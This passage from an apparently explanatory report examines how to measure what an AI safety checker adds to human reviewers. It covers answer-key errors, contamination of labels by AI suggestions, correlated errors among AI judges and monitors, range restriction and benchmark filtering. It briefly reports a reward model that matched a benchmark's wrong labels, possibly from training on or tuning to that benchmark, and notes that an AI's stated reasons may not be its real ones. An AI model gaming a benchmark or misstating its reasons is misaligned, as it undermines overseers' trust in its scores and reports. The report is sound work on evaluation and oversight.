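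Real mistakes are rarely spread so evenly. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check six benchmarks in their own subfields. On three of these, the experts examined 152 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had apparently got wrong. They attributed only four of the errors to the model and the rest to faults in the questions, the reference answers or the grading. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal to it. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 20 points below Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on that benchmark before the corrections, and both scored about 90% afterwards.

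GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after experts audited the benchmark. That rise may be slightly too large, because on this benchmark and three others the experts checked only questions on which the grader had rejected every one of the model's attempts. They therefore could not find cases where a wrong answer matched a wrong key. But on a condensed matter physics benchmark, where they did not restrict the audit this way, the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

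Auditing only some of the answer key is more of a problem when the company is comparing the AI with people. If the company re-examines the key only where the AI disagrees with it, the AI regains the points it lost to errors in the key, but the human reviewer may not. The company should also check the answers where the reviewer disagreed with the key, and a random sample of the rest.

*From Small to Large* (2026) audited the answer key for a set of medical exam questions. It mixed the suspect questions with 60 that all twelve models had answered correctly, and the auditor could not tell which were which. Removing the 125 questions with doubtful keys raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed the models' ranking. However, the auditor was itself an AI, and it usually rejected the official answer when most of the models agreed on a different one. If the auditor shares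 the models' mistakes, an audit like this could make a human baseline look worse than it is.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), on choosing the right meaning of a word in context, points out that wrong labels start to decide the ranking when the leading systems are within a point of each other. Its remedy is to let AIs suggest which labels to recheck but leave the decisions to people working independently.

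### Labels from the people being tested

Hunsley and Meyer warn of a *source overlap artifact*, in which the same source supplies both a predictor and the criterion. Suppose researchers diagnose adolescents by interviewing their parents, then compare how well parents' and teachers' questionnaires predict the diagnosis. The parents' questionnaires have an unfair advantage because parents will tend to repeat what they said in the interview, so the teachers' questionnaires have less chance to show that they add anything.

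The chatbot company would create this problem if it let its reviewer help write the key. Suppose that, to save money, it replaces the panel with the average of the reviewer's own rating and one from an equally reliable colleague who reads the same evidence. The reviewer's correlation with the key rises from 0.42 to 0.87, and the AI's rises from 0.57 to 0.77. The reviewer now looks better than the AI only because the reviewer's random errors are also in the key. The AI's increment falls from 0.147 to 0.068.

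Using different people for the baseline and the key removes this advantage, but the two groups may still share beliefs. If every specialist learned the same mistaken rule, reviewers who follow it will match the key, and an AI that doesn't will be marked wrong. Reliability estimates won't reveal the problem, because a mistake that everyone makes consistently counts as part of the true score.

### Labels that an AI wrote or influenced

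*Criterion contamination* occurs when the people who decide the criterion have seen the scores that the criterion is meant to check. In Hunsley and Meyer's example, teachers rate their pupils' intelligence after seeing the results of an intelligence test, and researchers then use those ratings to validate the test.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much an AI's score can rise when the answer key comes from people who have seen its suggestions. They had 410 people label excerpts from recorded conversations by theme, many of them about vaccination in New York. Some labelled the excerpts unaided, and others first saw an AI's suggestions. They scored the AI against the majority labels from each group, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the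 labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Meta's Llama scored 0.44 and 0.79 respectively.

The AI hadn't improved. Its suggestions might have corrected some human mistakes, since the task was subjective and the unaided labels were hardly authoritative, but the experiment can't show how often. One theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 of 200 excerpts to 19.

Contaminated labels can also look more trustworthy. When people labelled excerpts without help, all five labellers of an excerpt chose GPT-4's suggested theme only 8% of the time. When the suggestion was already highlighted on the screen, all five chose it 38% of the time. A company that judged quality by how often its labellers agreed would have preferred the contaminated labels. It should therefore collect the answer key, like the human baseline, from people who haven't seen the AI's output.

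When an AI writes the whole answer key, the distortion depends on whose answers are being graded. If the company's AI wrote the key for its own answers, it would score 100%, and every case in which the reviewer was right and the AI was wrong would count as the reviewer's mistake. There would then appear to be no AI errors for the reviewer to correct.

A different AI is a better marker, but it is still biased. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used one model's answers as the key for others. Models less accurate than the marker scored too high, especially if they came from the same developer, because the marker accepted mistakes it also made. More accurate models scored too low. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that AI judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy. An AI's mistakes are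 more like another AI's than a person's, so such a key is likely to put a human baseline at a disadvantage.

An AI can also learn the answer key's mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found mislabelled items using a statistical model of how AIs' answers vary with ability and with the question. One leading reward model matched the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have been trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it. Either way, scoring against the key would count its errors as knowledge that the reviewer lacked.

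### Repeating the ratings

The most direct remedy for a noisy baseline is to collect more ratings, but the Spearman–Brown formula works only if their errors are independent. AI judges show what happens when they aren't. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent judges that such a panel is worth is:

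effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × error correlation)

The nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 5% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Human reviewers with similar training could have the same problem to a lesser degree.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) recommends estimating shared mistakes from a small set of trusted examples. In up to 28% of its comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis had ignored the judges' shared errors. The chatbot company could have its panel spend extra time on a hundred answers and use those to check a larger, cheaper set of labels. Independent outcomes, such as the blood tests used as the criterion for the chest X-rays,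 are better still where they exist.

A second rating can also serve as an *instrument*. The analyst predicts the reviewer's first rating from the second rating and the AI signal, then uses this prediction in place of the first rating in the regression. Because the errors in the two ratings are unrelated, the prediction leaves out the error in the first. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), which studies how far people assume an AI would choose as they do, used participants' answers to similar problems this way. Every corrected estimate was larger than the ordinary one, as expected if random error had shrunk the ordinary estimates. The method fails if the reviewer remembers the first rating, or if something in the answer misleads the reviewer both times.

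### Correcting the analysis

Independent random error adds to the variance of the reviewer's scores but leaves their covariances with other measures unchanged. If the company knows the error variance, it can subtract it before calculating the weights, which is called an *errors-in-variables correction*. In the shared-evidence example, ordinary regression gives the reviewer a weight of 0.08 and the AI 0.52. After subtracting the error variance, which is half the variance of the reviewer's scores, the reviewer's weight is 0.85 and the AI's is 0.

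*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) applied such a correction when testing whether developers that have fallen behind catch up with their next model. If chance lowers the old model's rating, the developer seems to be further behind and to improve more with the next model. The leaderboard publishes an estimate of each rating's error variance, so the researchers could subtract it, assuming that the errors were independent across models and releases.

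Most companies won't know the error variance so exactly, and the correction is sensitive to it. If the company in the example assumed a reliability of 0.60 instead of 0.50, the AI would seem to add 0.036. If it assumed 0.47, the AI's weight would be −0.85, and the AI would look like a suppressor.

Westfall and Yarkoni therefore suggest that when there is only one rating per case, researchers try a range of reliabilities and report where the conclusion changes. In one of their analyses, a questionnaire's measure of honesty and humility predicted illegal drug use beyond five other personality traits only if the reliabilities were at least 0.78. Their estimates from the data averaged 0.74, so the evidence was weak at best.

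For a single human baseline, the company can find the turning point from three correlations:

break-even reliability = rYH × rAH / rYA

At this break-even reliability, the reviewer's random error would account for the AI's whole increment. For AI 1, it is 0.50 × 0.70 / 0.60 = 0.58, which is quite plausible for a single human rating, so AI 1 may have no information that the reviewer lacks. If the reviewer's reliability is 0.80, AI 1 still adds 0.068, about half of the original 0.123. For AI 2, the break-even reliability is 0.10. But the reviewer's scores correlate 0.50 with the panel's, so their reliability must be at least 0.50² = 0.25, because no true score can correlate more than 1 with anything. Random error in the reviewer's scores therefore can't explain all of AI 2's increment.

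With several ratings per case, the company can use a *latent-variable model*, which treats each rating as an imperfect sign of an unobserved judgment and estimates the rating error together with the model's other parameters. The usual method is structural equation modelling. Westfall and Yarkoni applied it to data from 604 adults who had completed two personality questionnaires. In ordinary regressions, the two questionnaires' measures of extraversion each seemed to add separately to the prediction of many kinds of behaviour. In the latent-variable models they almost never did, which makes sense if both measure the same trait.

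Accounting for measurement error takes a lot of data. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a new predictor that overlapped heavily with the old one and had a true partial correlation of 0.20 with the outcome. An 80% chance of detecting that correlation required about 200 cases if the old predictor had no measurement error, 400 if its reliability was 0.80, and 2,300 if its reliability was 0.40.

Correcting for measurement error doesn't always change the conclusion. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) describes an earlier study of more than 15,000 people, which tested whether reaction-time tests of prejudice predicted 250 outcomes beyond self-reports. Ordinary regression and latent-variable models, which correct for measurement error, agreed in 91% of the analyses. The self-reports averaged five questions, so they were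 probably more reliable than one reviewer's single rating.

The statistician Andrew Gelman accepts Westfall and Yarkoni's warning but is less hopeful about their remedy. In *Problems with “incremental validity”*, he supports latent-variable models in principle but thinks researchers often use structural equation models to separate things that the data can't separate. Yarkoni replied that he had disliked these models too, until his co-author persuaded him that the problem was how people used them. Gelman's doubt seems justified when each answer has only one rating, because the company then has to guess the reliability that the result depends on. A second independent rating of even a few hundred answers would let the company estimate that reliability.

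## Range restriction and the choice of test items

The choice of answers for the panel can distort an increment even if every rating is perfect. Employers have known a version of this problem for more than a century, because they learn how well people do a job only by hiring them.

### Learning only about the people hired

Suppose an employer tests 1,000 applicants, hires the 500 with the highest scores, and a year later compares those scores with job performance. Because the low scorers are missing, the scores vary less than they did among all the applicants, and their correlation with performance is lower. This is called *range restriction*. The employer wants the correlation among all the applicants, since the employer uses the test to choose among them.

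The effect can be large. According to Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, hiring the top half on a test reduces the standard deviation of its scores (the square root of the variance) to 0.60 of what it was. If r is the correlation among the people hired, and U is the applicants' standard deviation divided by theirs, the standard correction is:

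corrected correlation = r × U / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Here U is 1/0.60, or 1.67, so a correlation of 0.35 among the people hired becomes 0.53 among the applicants.

Psychologists call this formula Thorndike's Case II. It assumes that the employer selected on the test score alone, that performance rises with the score in a straight line, and that performance varies equally around that line at every score. The employer can't check the last two assumptions below the cutoff, because nobody there has a performance record. If everyone above the cutoff does the job equally well, r is zero and the correction leaves it at zero, even if the test kept out many people who would have failed.

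The first assumption rarely holds either. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls direct selection exceedingly rare, because employers nearly always use interviews or other information as well. Other formulas cover indirect selection, but they all need some measure of how much more the applicants varied than the people hired.

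### Halving the spread of the reviewer's ratings

The chatbot company can restrict its own data in the same way. AI 1's scores correlate 0.60 with the panel's ratings and 0.70 with the reviewer's, and the reviewer's ratings correlate 0.50 with the panel's. Suppose the company saves money by sending the panel only the quarter of answers that the reviewer rated most dangerous. If the reviewer's ratings follow a bell curve, this roughly halves their standard deviation.

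| | All answers | Half the usual spread |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's R² | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| R² with AI 1 added | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| AI 1's share of the explained variance | 33% | 66% |
| Fall in average squared error from adding AI 1 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| Share of the reviewer's remaining error that AI 1 removes | 16% | 16% |

Over all answers, the panel's ratings have a variance of 1, of which the reviewer's ratings explain 0.25. Halving the spread of the reviewer's ratings divides that part by four, to about 0.06, and leaves the other 0.75 unchanged. AI 1 explains 0.123 of that 0.75 in both sets. Its share of the variance that it and the reviewer explain together doubles only because the reviewer's part has shrunk.

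An evaluator who reported only the shares would credit AI 1 with a third of the predictive power in one study and two-thirds in the other, although neither the reviewer nor the AI had changed. Even the rise in R² goes from 0.12 to 0.15, because the same contribution is divided by a smaller total variance. The company should therefore report the last two rows of the table, which measure what the AI contributes given the human judgment. The final row is the squared *partial correlation*, which compares the AI's contribution with the variance the reviewer leaves unexplained rather than with the total variance.

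These two figures stay the same only if the AI is equally useful at every level of the reviewer's ratings. An AI that mostly catches dangers in answers the reviewer rates as harmless would add little in a sample of the most alarming answers. The AI's value for decisions can also change, because it depends on how many answers lie close to the threshold for withdrawal.

It also matters whose scores determined the selection. Suppose AI 1 screens the traffic and passes only the most alarming answers to the reviewer, so that the AI's scores have half their usual spread. The reviewer then adds as much to AI 1 as before, but adding AI 1 to the reviewer reduces squared error by only 0.048 instead of 0.123. An evaluation that used only these cases would miss three-fifths of the AI's contribution.

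The regression weights survive both kinds of selection. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, point out that direct selection on a predictor distorts correlations but not regression coefficients. In all three versions of the example, the equation is:

predicted danger = 0.16 × reviewer's score + 0.49 × AI's score

The average squared error around this prediction is also 0.627 each time. If the company has the reviewer's and the AI's scores for all its traffic, it can recover the full R² from a restricted sample by applying the equation to every answer, labelled or not. The predictions then have a variance of 0.373. Adding the error of 0.627 gives a total variance of 1, so R² is 0.37.

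### Keeping the items that the AI gets wrong

Test designers often select items by whether someone answered them correctly. The regression method can't correct for this selection, because correctness depends on the criterion as well as on the scores.

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of 1,000 items and a human on 80%, and their errors are independent. The human is then right on 80 of the AI's 100 errors, or 8% of all items. The designer finds the test too easy and randomly discards items that the AI got right until the AI's accuracy falls to 65%. That leaves 286 items, including all 100 of the AI's errors.

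| | All 1,000 items | The 286 kept |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 90% | 65% |
| Human accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Only the human is right | 8% | 28% |
| Only the AI is right | 18% | 13% |
| Human's share of the cases where only one is right | 31% | 68% |

The opportunity for human correction has more than tripled. If only the two answers are available, following the AI is the better policy for the full set, but following the human is better for the filtered set. A company that chose its policy from the filtered set and applied it to ordinary traffic would be right 80% of the time instead of 90%.

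The filter doesn't change the human's accuracy on the AI's errors, which is 80% in both sets because the designer kept all of those errors. But a reviewer at work doesn't know which answers are errors, and the filter greatly changes the chance that a disagreement with the AI is justified.

The designer can correct for the discarded items by keeping a record of them. The 186 remaining items that the AI got right represent an original 900, so each should count about 4.8 times. This weighting returns the opportunity to 8%. It works only because the designer discarded items at random. If the designer had discarded every item of a certain kind, no weighting could show how people would have done on that kind.

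### Benchmarks built to be hard

Designers have good reasons to filter. A benchmark on which every model scores 98% can't rank them. The smaller set in the example also contains all 80 items where the human could help, at less than a third of the cost. To find tasks with enough room for improvement, Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty benchmarks, tested the promising ones on samples of 100 to 200 items, and required the screening model to score below 70%.

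Such *headroom rules* are sensible for comparing ways of combining answers, but they push up the opportunity. The opportunity can't exceed the AI's error rate, which was 34.7% for Sonnet in that study, and people were right on about 37% of those errors. If Sonnet were wrong on 5% of everyday cases and people corrected the same proportion, the opportunity would be under 2% instead of 12.7%. (People might correct a different proportion of everyday errors, so this is only a guide to the size of the effect.)

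*Adversarial filtering* selects individual items that a model fails. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, rejected questions that leading models could already answer. The filter model is usually not the one under test, but the two may make similar mistakes. Suppose the filter model and the tested AI are each right 90% of the time, a human is right 80% of the time, and their errors correlate as Shi and colleagues found (0.60 between two models and 0.41 between people and models). On the items that the filter model fails, the tested AI would be right 36% of the time and the human 31%. Filtering alone would cut the AI's lead from 10 points to 5.

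If the model under test was also used to filter the items, its answers from the filtering stage shouldn't count towards its score. A model that makes random errors on 10% of items would score zero on the items it failed, but about 90% on the same items if it tried again.

Some filters use people instead. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and its "Diamond" subset keeps those that expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. An AI will seem to add a lot to a non-expert's judgment on these questions, partly because the designers removed the ones that non-experts could answer. But if an evaluator took an expert baseline from the checkers' own answers, it would be close to perfect by design, and the AI would have almost nothing to add.

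### Low-confidence and escalated cases

Selecting items by the AI's confidence is less misleading, because a company will still know that confidence when the system is in use. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking hybrid could therefore send low-confidence sentences to people, although no rule could send them exactly the sentences that the AI will get wrong.

Even so, any gain applies only to the selected cases, which were about 15% of the sentences in that study. An evaluator who reports such a gain should also report what share of the traffic the subset represents. Measures of the AI's skill within the subset will look poor because its confidence hardly varies there.

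Companies may also escalate the cases where the reviewer and the AI disagree, which produces a very misleading sample for measuring shared errors. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so their errors in this sample have a correlation of −1 whatever their skills. In the earlier example with independent errors, the reviewer is right 80% of the time and the AI 70% of the time. They disagree on 380 of 1,000 answers, and the reviewer is right on 240 of those and the AI on 140.

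The company can still calculate the reviewer's true lead from these cases. Dividing the difference of 100 by the 1,000 answers gives 10 percentage points, because agreements add equally to both scores. But the sample contains none of the 60 answers that both judged wrongly, and an overseer has most reason to worry about those errors because nobody catches them.

### Outcomes known only for flagged answers

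The selective labels problem, in which a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done, is an extreme form of range restriction. In the first chatbot example, the reviewer flagged 200 answers, and the dose checker flagged 100 others that the reviewer had passed. Suppose the company sends the panel only the answers that the reviewer flags. Every danger that the checker caught then goes unlabelled. The checker flagged none of the 200 labelled answers, so its signal doesn't vary in the labelled data and its increment there is zero.

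Treating unlabelled answers as safe is even worse. The reviewer would then seem right on 95% of answers, because every missed danger would count as a correct pass. The 90 dangers that the checker caught would count as false alarms. Adding the checker would appear to lower accuracy from 95% to 85%, when it actually raises accuracy from 80% to 88%.

The remedy is to give every kind of answer some known chance of reaching the panel. The company could label every answer that either the AI or the overseer flags, plus a random 100 of the 700 that neither flags, and count each of those 100 seven times. About nine of the 100 should be unsafe, which implies that both missed roughly 60 unsafe answers. This takes 400 panel investigations instead of 1,000, although the estimate of missed answers will be rough.

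The extra 100 unflagged answers must be chosen at random. If the reviewer picks them, some will be answers that seemed suspicious for reasons nobody recorded, and the sample will differ from the other unflagged answers in ways that weighting can't correct. Employers face the same difficulty. Sackett and colleagues observe that hiring decisions usually draw on information that no one quantifies, such as a manager's impression.

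### Did hiring research overcorrect?

For decades, employers and researchers relied on estimates of how well hiring methods predict job performance that depended on a correction for range restriction. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review reported only correlations corrected for range restriction and for errors in the performance ratings. Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had often applied the range restriction correction where it wasn't appropriate.

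Meta-analyses seldom have the applicants' standard deviation for every study they pool. Researchers therefore averaged the restriction in the studies that reported it and applied that average to every study. Those that reported it were typically *predictive* studies, in which the employer tests applicants and measures their performance later. But about 80% of the studies were *concurrent*, in which researchers tested people who already had the job. The employer had hired those people on some other basis, so the new test's scores should have lost much less of their spread.

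The loss depends on how closely the new test correlates with whatever the employer used before. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation much above 0.50 between different kinds of hiring method. At that level, the new test keeps at least 90% of its spread unless the employer hired fewer than about one applicant in ten. They therefore left out the correction wherever they had no sound estimate of the restriction. (One of the journal's reviewers asked why they hadn't published this 40 years earlier.)

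The table gives some of the old and new correlations with job performance. Newer data account for part of the change.

| Predictor | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

For cognitive tests, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) gives an even lower figure of 0.22, based on studies from this century.

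The new figures also change what each predictor adds to the others. Sackett and colleagues combined six common predictors and then gave the cognitive test a weight of zero. This lowered the combined correlation with performance from 0.66 to 0.46 with the old figures, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the new ones. The cognitive test's contribution to R² was therefore 0.22 with the old figures and 0.06 with the new ones. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) likewise concludes that leaving out cognitive tests generally has little or no effect on how well employers predict performance.

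Schmidt and Hunter used the cognitive test as the baseline and measured how much each other method added to it. With their figures, adding a structured interview raises the correlation from 0.51 to 0.63, a gain of 24%. With the new figures and the same correlation of 0.30 between the two methods, adding the interview raises it from 0.31 to 0.46, a gain of 49%. The work sample's gain stays at 24%, but only because its own correlation fell by the same proportion as the cognitive test's. The amount the interview adds to R² fell from 0.14 to 0.12, so whether the interview adds more or less with the new figures depends on the measure.

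### The critics and the replies

Oh and colleagues objected that a lack of data on range restriction doesn't mean no restriction occurred. They cited evidence that people in a job typically have about 70% of the usual spread on cognitive tests, compared with more than 90% on personality traits. They also saw no compelling evidence that predictive and concurrent studies differ in range restriction. A 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and colleagues, which they quoted, found roughly equal correlations in the two. They proposed instead estimating the applicants' spread from national norms for job applicants, reduced by about 10% because people who apply for the same job are more alike.

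Sackett, Berry and colleagues' *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* responds that the critics quoted only half of Schmitt's sentence. The other half concerned predictive studies in which the employer had used the test to hire. For cognitive tests, the average correlation was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer ignored the test, and 0.26 where the employer used it. This supports Sackett's main point, although it doesn't show that concurrent studies have no range restriction.

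Much of the remaining disagreement concerns the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US government test that supplied most of the older evidence. In 1983, John Hunter estimated that employees' scores had 67% of the spread of applicants' scores. Jesús Salgado and Silvia Moscoso later went back to the technical reports and got 77%, which becomes 86% after the 10% adjustment. By the Case II formula, an observed correlation of 0.25 would become 0.36 if the figure is 67% and 0.29 if it is 86%. Newer studies of the same test, covering about 38,000 people, suggest even less restriction.

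Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that employers select for ability even without a test, through interviews and educational requirements, and that people move towards jobs that suit their abilities. This is plausible, but it only partly answers the point about restriction. If people apply for jobs that suit their abilities, the applicants for a job are already more alike in ability, and the correction should cover only the further narrowing between applicants and job holders.

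Schoen, in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomed the lower figures but called any use of corrected correlations for hiring a dubious practice. Sackett and colleagues still defend correction in principle, because an employer needs to know how well a test works among applicants. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), they again favour correcting whenever the necessary data exist.

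Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that the new ranking compares some corrected figures with uncorrected ones, so a predictor could rank lower merely because nobody corrected its figure. They would treat every predictor the same way and test how much the results depend on the assumptions. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these complaints are unrelated to their rule of leaving out doubtful corrections. In September 2025, several of the critics published *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

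Bobko and colleagues have a point about comparisons, since restricting only the reviewer's ratings doubled AI 1's apparent share in the chatbot example. But giving every predictor the same correction would repeat the original mistake if some had lost more of their spread than others. Sackett and colleagues make a strong case against the uniform correction, though the true figure for cognitive tests remains uncertain because for most of the old studies nobody recorded how much the applicants' scores varied. The chatbot company can avoid that uncertainty by saving the reviewer's and the AI's scores for every answer, including those it never sends to the panel.

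## What an evaluation should report, and the case against it

If the chatbot company keeps the verdicts of its reviewers and its AI checker, it can report on a single page what the checker adds. The table below does this for a new checker, using invented figures. The company drew 1,000 answers at random from a month's traffic, and its panel found 300 of them unsafe. For each answer, the company picked two reviewers at random. One judged it without help, and the other judged it after seeing the checker's verdict.

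| What the company reports | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Overseers | 12 staff reviewers with at least a year's experience, three minutes per answer |
| Choice of answers | Random, none discarded |
| Reviewers' accuracy before help | 80% |
| Reviewers' reliability | 0.55, from second readings of 300 answers |
| Checker's accuracy alone | 84% |
| Accuracy of the best combination | 88% |
| Available gain | 8 points (6 to 10) |
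| Reviewers' accuracy with help | 85% |
| Realised gain | 5 points (3 to 7) |
| Reviewers with help, compared with the checker alone | 1 point (−1 to 3) |
| Reverse increment (what the reviewers add to the checker) | 4 points (2 to 6) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. The best combination withdraws an answer if either the reviewer or the checker flags it. The company chose this rule using a separate set of answers.

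The combination beats the checker by 4 points, so the reviewers are still needed, though a buyer who saw only the two accuracy figures might conclude otherwise. Reviewers who see the checker's verdict gain only 5 of the 8 available points, and they may do no better than the checker alone. So the company should have its reviewers judge without seeing the checker's verdict, and then apply the rule.

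Noise in the reviewers' verdicts can't explain the checker's whole contribution. By the break-even formula, the verdicts' reliability would have to be about 0.24 for noise to explain all of it, but the actual reliability is 0.55.

The company should also publish the counts behind the percentages, so that readers can apply their own costs.

| | Unsafe answers | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 70 | 10 |
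| Only the reviewer flags | 60 | 20 |
| Only the checker flags | 110 | 30 |
| Neither flags | 60 | 640 |

If the company loses 7 for each missed danger and 3 for each false alarm, it would lose 1.28 per answer with the reviewers alone and 0.60 with the combination. The combination raises accuracy by only eight points but cuts losses by more than half.

The intervals account only for chance variation in which answers the company sampled. Twelve reviewers is a small sample, so a claim about reviewers in general would need wider intervals.

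### Published guidance and current practice

Developers already have guidance on some of these rows. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, a developer that uses a human baseline reports how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, their scores, the resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the AI's. A developer without a human baseline explains why one would be unsuitable or impractical and offers another point of comparison.

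*Evaluation Cards* (2026) provides a more general checklist. It includes piloting the test and calibrating its baselines, explaining why the answer key is valid, and reporting where the items came from and how representative they are.

None of STREAM's criteria covers whether the people and the AI make the same mistakes. A developer could meet all the criteria on baselines and still report only the people's average score and the AI's. Those two averages can't show whether the AI would add anything to the people's judgment.

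Reports sometimes omit even the averages. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the STREAM standard. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of 23 criteria, and none met the other seven. Only the Gemini report gave no human scores for a virology test, though it was also the only one to give confidence intervals for that test.

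Reed and colleagues then compared Gemini's results with published expert scores. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. But the virology comparison was unequal, because the experts had to find every correct option and the model had to pick only one. This difference in format can affect scores a good deal. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one option, but 44% and 35% respectively when they had to find every correct one. To calculate an increment, an evaluator needs people and the AI to answer the same questions in the same format.

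More recent reports include evidence about people who use the AI. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers two biology uplift trials and expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assesses both what the model adds to a person's abilities and whether it can replace a person. Anthropic judges that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

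*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that card, reports a consensus that the model could do most of the steps but left narrow gaps. A rating like this doesn't show how much a particular person would gain, because someone who could fill those gaps would gain far more than someone who couldn't. Developers could run the same kind of trial with their own safety reviewers, who also need to know what an AI adds to their work.

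### Choosing a checker and paying for a reviewer

The argument for the longer report is that people use evaluations to make decisions that accuracy alone doesn't support. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat benchmarks as measuring instruments, like psychological tests. A score measures how well a model did on one dataset and one task, and any wider conclusion needs further assumptions. They ask researchers to state the conclusion they want to draw, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence.

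One of their examples is WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts. A policymaker can use it to choose a forecasting model only if its scores reflect the consequences of decisions based on the forecasts. Similarly, a company that knows a checker is right 84% of the time can conclude that it will improve reviewers' decisions only by assuming that it catches things the reviewers miss. Measuring the available gain tests that assumption directly. In the regression example, if the company had chosen between AI 1 and AI 2 by accuracy, it would have bought the assistant that added less.

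The reverse increment helps the company decide whether human review is still worth its cost. Under the combination rule, the company withdraws everything the checker flags, so the reviewers need to read only the 780 answers it passes. At three minutes each, this takes 39 hours. In that time the reviewers catch 60 more dangers, or one every 39 minutes, and raise 20 false alarms. A manager can compare those figures with the reviewers' wages and the harm from a missed danger.

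### Expense, narrow samples and missing answer keys

Human judgments are expensive and new models appear often, but most of the expense falls on the first evaluation. The reviewers' unaided verdicts and the panel's findings don't depend on the checker, so the company can reuse them for every later checker it runs on the same answers. It can then recalculate the available gain and the reverse increment with no new human work. Only measuring the realised gain requires people to work with the new checker.

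The stored verdicts go out of date. Traffic changes, test answers can leak into a model's training data, and reviewers who use a checker every day may learn from it or stop looking for the dangers it usually catches. The company could reduce the problem by replacing a tenth of the answers each month and checking whether unaided accuracy changes, but it would still have to pay for new verdicts.

Critics can also object that an increment applies only to the group of overseers who were tested. Twelve experienced reviewers may gain little from a checker that would help a new recruit a great deal. This is true, which is why an evaluation should describe its overseers. It is also a reason not to report accuracy alone, because a checker's accuracy on a given test is the same for every buyer, while its value depends on the buyer's reviewers. A developer can't recruit reviewers from every customer,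 but it could give customers its AI's output on each test item, privately if needed to keep the test from leaking. Each customer could then collect verdicts from its own staff and calculate its own increment.

When an AI acts without human review, accuracy is a better measure than the increment. If a filter blocks thousands of messages a second and nobody reviews them, for example, it doesn't matter how much its mistakes overlap with those a person would have made. If some mistakes do more harm than others, average loss is better than accuracy.

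The lack of an answer key is a harder problem. Nobody may know whether a plan for safety research is sound, or whether an AI's stated reason for an action is its real one. Evaluators can plant errors in the material, wait for events to reveal the answer, or pay a panel to investigate a small sample. But planted errors test only whether overseers notice the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Without any key, the company can still measure how reliable its reviewers are and how often they disagree with the AI, but it can't calculate how much the AI adds beyond their own judgment.

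An evaluation without an answer key couldn't calculate the AI's accuracy either, so the lack of a key is no reason to prefer accuracy. But the need for a key does limit the whole approach, and people may need an AI's help most on questions whose answers they can't check.

### Guarantees when the AI's quality is uncertain

Even where there is a key, it covers only past cases. The company wants to use the checker on next month's answers, and the checker may be less accurate on those. Byun and Wilder work out what an overseer can guarantee in that situation. They rescale the human judgment as a regression would, and treat whatever the criterion doesn't explain in each signal as error. The overseer can guarantee an improvement by giving the AI some positive weight only if:

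largest possible error covariance < lowest possible AI–criterion covariance × error share of the human judgment

Covariance is correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the last term is the share of the human judgment's variance that is error. The more the AI repeats the human's errors, the better the AI must be, or the worse the human, for the AI to add anything to the human's judgment. If their errors have a zero or negative correlation, any positive lower limit on the AI's covariance with the criterion is enough to show that the AI adds something.

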